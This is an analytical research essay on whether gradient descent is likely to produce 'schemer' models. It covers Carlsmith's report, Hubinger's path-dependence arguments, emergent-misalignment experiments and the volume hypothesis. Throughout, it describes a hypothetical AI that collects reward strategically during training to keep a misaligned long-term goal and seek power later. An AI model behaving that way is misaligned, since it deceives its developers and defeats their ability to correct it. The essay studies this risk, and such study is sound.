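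1. When the model becomes situationally aware, it probably isn't pursuing a max-reward goal yet.
2. By then, it knows enough about its training to earn full reward strategically, whatever its goal.
3. The easiest way for SGD to bring the model to full reward is to turn it into a schemer.

If all three are true, SGD will turn the model into a schemer.

For example, suppose a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins, but the model has learned to collect any round gold object. It loses some reward whenever it picks up something that isn't a coin. Training could correct this goal, or it could extend it to collecting as many round gold objects as possible over all time. If a model with the extended goal concludes that high reward now will let it keep that goal and pursue it freely later, it will collect only coins for as long as training lasts. It will therefore get the maximum reward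 even though its goal is still wrong.

Carlsmith grants the second premise, which follows from the definition of situational awareness. Developers could try to make the first premise false by giving the model a good goal early. This works only if the early goal, besides not being a schemer's, already earns full reward or is so close to a harmless goal with full reward that SGD finds the harmless goal first.

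The third premise needs the most support, because many other changes would also earn full reward. The model could come to care about reward itself, or about a goal that coincides with the intended one on all the training data. The main reason to expect a schemer instead is that so many goals could motivate scheming that at least one may be close to the model's current goal. For example, a model that wants to solve a mathematics problem might become a schemer if training made it want to solve many more problems, or made it less willing to risk a wrong answer.

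### Why a harmless goal might be closer

Gradient descent can't jump to a distant goal, however good the result would be, because each small step has to increase the reward. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, describes the change from wanting gold coins in the next episode to wanting them forever as a short and simple modification. (An episode is roughly the period over which training rewards the model's actions.) Carlsmith asks whether the gradient would reveal the benefit of that change. If caring about coins over a slightly longer period earns no extra reward, the gradient doesn't push toward a longer-term goal.

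Training can reach the farther of two goals, as a simple example shows. Suppose x measures how far training has corrected a model's idea of a coin, and y measures how far it has extended the model's goal in time. The reward rises steadily from 90% to 100% as x goes from 0 to 1. It also jumps to 100% when y reaches 0.5, but smaller values of y don't raise it. Training starts at (0, 0), which is 0.5 from the schemer at (0, 0.5) and 1 from the corrected goal at (1, 0). The gradient points only along x, so training reaches the corrected goal.

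Now suppose extending the goal helps gradually, and the model earns full reward once x + 2y = 1. Small steps from (0, 0) then lead to (0.2, 0.4), the nearest full-reward point. The longer time horizon accounts for 80% of the improvement, but training still produces a mixture of the two changes.

Carlsmith considers incrementalism a relatively strong objection, especially if SGD would also have to build new machinery for strategic reasoning. He doesn't think it is decisive, because SGD might find a gradual route to scheming in a model with so many parameters.

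Another objection is that earlier training has moved the model towards goals that earn reward. Changing "round gold objects" to "gold coins" may be as easy as extending the original goal in time. Carlsmith replies with an analogy. If there are 10 Mexican and 100 Chinese restaurants within ten miles of someone's house, the nearest is probably Chinese, even if each Mexican restaurant is as likely to be close as each Chinese one. If the locations are random and independent, the probability is 100/110, or about 91%.

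The analogy depends on that independence, and Carlsmith notes in a footnote that it works less well if the Chinese restaurants are all in the same neighbourhood. Schemer-like goals might be similarly grouped, because a model that cares only about the current episode needs a longer time horizon before it can have any of them. If lengthening the horizon takes more work than correcting the goal, it makes no difference how many schemer-like goals a longer horizon would allow.

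Real models may also lack a separate component that contains a goal. Carlsmith considers the possibility that a model is a tangle of habits and heuristics, most of them aimed at succeeding within an episode. Redirecting them all towards long-term power seems harder than adjusting them to earn a little more reward in the way they already do.

These objections leave Carlsmith with "some substantive additional worry about schemers". In *Summing up*, the report's closing assessment, he estimates about a 25% probability that seeking power would be a substantial part of why a somewhat better-than-human model performs well in training. The estimate assumes standard training on varied, long real-world tasks, and a model that is situationally aware and coherently pursues goals. It covers every route to scheming, and Carlsmith describes it as a gut estimate.

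He also warns against relying too much on the number of possible goals. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, 100 training updates that each ruled out half of the remaining goals could cancel that advantage. The outcome then depends on whether training actively works against schemers, for instance because their extra reasoning lowers their reward.

### What "near" means

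Carlsmith refers to nearness without measuring it. He means whichever change SGD will in fact make, which he describes as roughly the direction in which reward rises most steeply. He also uses a looser picture in which SGD can do only a limited amount of work and changes the goal with as little work as possible.

Under the first definition, the nearest change is whichever one SGD makes, so a forecaster can't use nearness to predict the outcome without already knowing what SGD will do. The looser picture could support a forecast if someone specified how to measure work. But the two meanings can conflict. In the three-layer diagonal network that Woodworth and colleagues analysed, following the gradient from a very small initialisation leads towards (1, 1, 0), while the nearest solution is (0, 0, 2.5).

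No known formula converts the distance between two descriptions of goals into a distance between weights. Replacing "in this episode" with "forever" is a small change to an English sentence, but the corresponding change in the weights could be small or large.

The mathematical results on gradient descent could support the claim that training ends at the full-reward setting nearest to its start, which is only part of the third premise. They can't show that the model at that setting is a schemer. The theorem is exact for linear models and holds approximately for lazy fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. Lazy training can't create new features, so the theorem would be most relevant if scheming required only redirecting existing abilities.

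Azizan and colleagues' theorem for models that start close to a solution might apply to a model that already earns nearly full reward, but it doesn't cover Adam. The bound for wide networks is too loose to predict whether training will produce a harmless goal or a schemer when both are at similar distances from the starting point.

The result closest in subject is Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem that reinforcement learning reaches the always-correct policy nearest to the original model in KL divergence. However, Hubinger points out that a deceptive model and an aligned one can behave identically throughout training. If they give every training answer the same probability, they have the same KL divergence from the original model on the training inputs. A forecaster may be able to use the theorem to predict what the model will do in training, but not which goal produces that behaviour.

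### Narrow and broad misalignment

Nobody has measured how far a model would have to move to become a schemer, but researchers have compared distances in a simpler case. When developers fine-tune a language model on harmful examples from one field, such as bad medical advice, the model often gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A narrow solution, in which the model gives bad advice only about medicine, would also seem to fit the training data.

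In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to be misaligned only in medicine and compared this narrow solution with the broad one. They fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Adding good advice from other fields didn't confine the misalignment to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad advice made up a sixth of the data, and with much less bad advice it hardly learned the medical task. The researchers succeeded by penalising KL divergence from the original chat model on questions from other fields.

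| Training | Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice from other fields | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The penalty had to be strong. With a weaker penalty, a model could show no general misalignment until Soligo and colleagues scaled up its fine-tuned parameters. The misalignment then appeared, which showed that the model had learned the broad behaviour in a suppressed form.

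They compared three pairs of solutions, all trained in layer 24. One pair used a steering vector, a single list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. The other two pairs used LoRA adapters of rank 1 or 32, which change a weight matrix by adding the product of two smaller matrices. A steering vector of length zero leaves the model unchanged, so the vector's length measures distance from the original model. For a LoRA adapter, the size of the weight change is not the same as the distance the two smaller matrices moved.

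Soligo and colleagues scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss on the medical data. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm than the broad ones to reach their lowest loss. Even at its best scale, the narrow solution had a higher loss than the broad one.

This second result limits what the comparison shows about distance. The nearest-minimum claim is about solutions with equally low loss, but here the broad solution has both a lower loss and a smaller norm, so the lower loss alone could lead training to it.

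Soligo and colleagues also measured the norm after they had trained both solutions and already knew that ordinary training produces the broad one, so they weren't using it to forecast the outcome. A forecaster would have to find both solutions before the ordinary run, and finding the narrow one took a separate, specially designed run.

Soligo and colleagues also tested the effect of the starting point more directly. They trained a model to the narrow solution, then removed the KL penalty and continued training on the medical data. Both the steering vectors and the LoRA adapters moved to the broad solution. If distance from the start of this second stage had decided the outcome, the model should have stayed at the narrow solution or found a similar one nearby. The move suggests that the narrow solution wasn't a minimum of the medical loss and that no high barrier separated it from the broad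 one.

Distance in outputs would have given the wrong forecast. The broad solution's KL divergence from the chat model was about twice the narrow solution's, on medical questions as well as general ones, so a forecaster looking for the smallest change in behaviour would have chosen the narrow solution. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning, so this result doesn't contradict it.

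The stability test used noise. If x is the trained vector or matrix and y is a random one perpendicular to it, the disturbed version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where ε sets the amount of noise. The narrow solution's performance deteriorated faster in all three pairs. If y has the same length as x, so that the formula preserves the total length, a larger solution receives more noise in absolute terms. The narrow solution's apparent fragility could then partly reflect its larger norm.

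### Why the broad solution might fit better

It's surprising that a model should learn to give bad medical advice better by giving bad advice about everything. One hypothesis in the discussion of the post is that a narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not. If it gives a medical question a 95% chance of being medical, and so gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95, its loss on that answer is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. A model that always gives bad advice can avoid this loss. Misclassifying a medical question adds much more loss, since a probability of 0.01 for the bad answer gives a loss of about 4.6. Another commenter objected that language models are good at recognizing medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical.

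Another objection in the comments on Soligo and colleagues' post is that the KL penalty could explain the narrow solution's higher loss, because adding a second objective usually worsens performance on the first. The experiment that removed the penalty partly answers this. With only the medical loss to minimize, training moved the model from the narrow solution to the broad one.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for alternatives without a penalty by varying the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong runs that were better aligned on general questions at a similar or lower training loss. They also found that a model's internal activations on the test questions could predict its alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning. The activations were recorded before that fine-tuning, so this result is closer to a forecast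 than the comparison of norms is.

The broad solutions to different tasks may also be close to one another. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that fine-tuning on different narrow harmful datasets changes the weights in similar directions, and that models on the straight line between two such solutions remain harmful. These results support a version of the valley claim for the broad solutions but don't explain why training avoids the narrow ones.

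Some details of the setup can change which solution training finds. When Soligo and colleagues trained an adapter in layer 29, 30 or 31 instead of layer 24, it sometimes learned a narrow solution, though the model then gave little bad medical advice. Repeated training on a handful of examples could also produce narrow behaviour, again with much less bad advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that emergent misalignment is sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. A few good examples appeared to reverse it almost at once, but differences in response length largely explained the effect. After the experimenters equalized the lengths, models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalization as still contested.

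### Path dependence

The nearest-goal argument assumes that a model's goal partway through training affects its final goal. Carlsmith notes that this may be false, because if SGD favours one kind of model strongly enough, long enough training will produce it whatever goal the model had earlier.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. At the high extreme Hubinger describes, similar training runs can produce very different models, so a forecaster has to study the course of training. At the low extreme, they produce essentially the same simple model, whatever happened early on.

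The nearest-minimum claim describes a case between low and high path dependence. In linear regression, the endpoint depends on the starting point but not on the step size or the order of the examples. A forecaster needs something similar to hold for large models to predict their goals from nearness. With low path dependence, distance from the model's current goal would be irrelevant, and with high path dependence, the current goal wouldn't be enough to predict the result. Hubinger acknowledges that intermediate cases exist.

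Hubinger finds evidence for both high and low path dependence, and leans slightly towards low. When researchers repeatedly fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on the same data, some of the resulting models generalized very differently. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights, so distance from those weights can't by itself explain why they ended differently. The evidence for low path dependence includes networks trained on arithmetic, which sometimes perform badly on new problems for a long time and then learn the exact method. Mingard and colleagues also found that the probability of reaching a particular model by gradient descent is similar to the probability of finding it by sampling random weights and keeping those that fit the data.

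For high path dependence, Hubinger compares how many changes training must make to reach an aligned or a deceptive model, and how much each change improves performance. He argues that an aligned model has to refine its goal through many corrections, each improving performance less than the last, while a deceptive model needs only a longer time horizon. Carlsmith questions this comparison because he doesn't see why SGD couldn't move directly to the correct goal. For low path dependence, Hubinger compares how simple each model is to specify and how much computation it needs. Deceptive models can have simpler goals but must do extra reasoning. Hubinger considers deception the likely default in both cases, but he doesn't measure any of these quantities in an actual deceptive model.

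### The volume hypothesis

Mingard and colleagues' result is also evidence for the volume hypothesis, the idea that training favours behaviours that a larger share of parameter settings produce. In the strongest form of the hypothesis, training selects parameters θ with a probability density proportional to ρ(θ)e^(−L(θ)), where ρ is the starting distribution and L is the loss. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think this is probably false for real networks. A weaker version, which they consider more realistic, is that the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the probability, under ρ, of the neighbourhood around it.

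Volume can easily outweigh distance. Suppose the starting distribution is normal and centred on the initial weights, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A small region at a distance of 2 is about 4.5 times less probable than an equally large region at a distance of 1. But if the farther region is twice as wide in each of 10 directions, it has 1,024 times the volume, so it is far more probable overall.

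Scherlis and Belrose developed a way to estimate such volumes around a trained network. They choose random directions from its weights and search along each one for the distance r at which the outputs have changed by a set amount of KL divergence. For a network with n parameters, the volume is

V = (S/n) × average of rⁿ

where S is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. A few long directions dominate the average. With 1,000 parameters, a direction only 1% longer than another contributes about 21,000 times as much. A random sample usually misses the longest directions, so Scherlis and Belrose sample flat directions more often, using Adam's running averages of squared gradients to find them, and correct for the uneven sampling. They also weight the volume by the starting distribution, because some directions never affect the outputs and would make the volume infinite.

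For the Pythia language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 that random initial weights would behave almost like the trained model. The estimated volume fell as training progressed. They also trained an image classifier to do badly on held-out images while still fitting its training data. By the end of training, this classifier had a smaller volume than a normally trained one, as the hypothesis would predict if networks that generalize well fill more of parameter space.

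This is weak evidence that volume determines where training ends. The altered classifier was trained with a different loss function, which pushed it towards bad generalization, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training reaches solutions in proportion to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes, and that no specific version of the hypothesis has been confirmed or refuted. They suggest instead estimating how much of the space of starting weights leads to each final behaviour, which would test the hypothesis directly.

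If the hypothesis is right, training could be likely to produce schemer-like goals even if they aren't near the model's current goal. But the number of such goals doesn't determine how much of parameter space they occupy. Suppose they outnumber harmless goals by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. For a probability as small as the one for Pythia, changing the exponent by one part in 10 million changes the probability by a larger factor, 10³⁶. A single harmless goal could therefore occupy more of parameter space than all the schemer-like goals together, or far less.

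The experiments on medical advice can't separate the effect of volume from that of distance either. The broad solution tolerates more noise relative to its size, which suggests it may fill more volume, but it also has a smaller norm and a lower loss. To tell which of these matters, researchers would need two solutions with the same loss, one nearer to the start and the other larger in volume, and would have to predict before the training run which one it would find.
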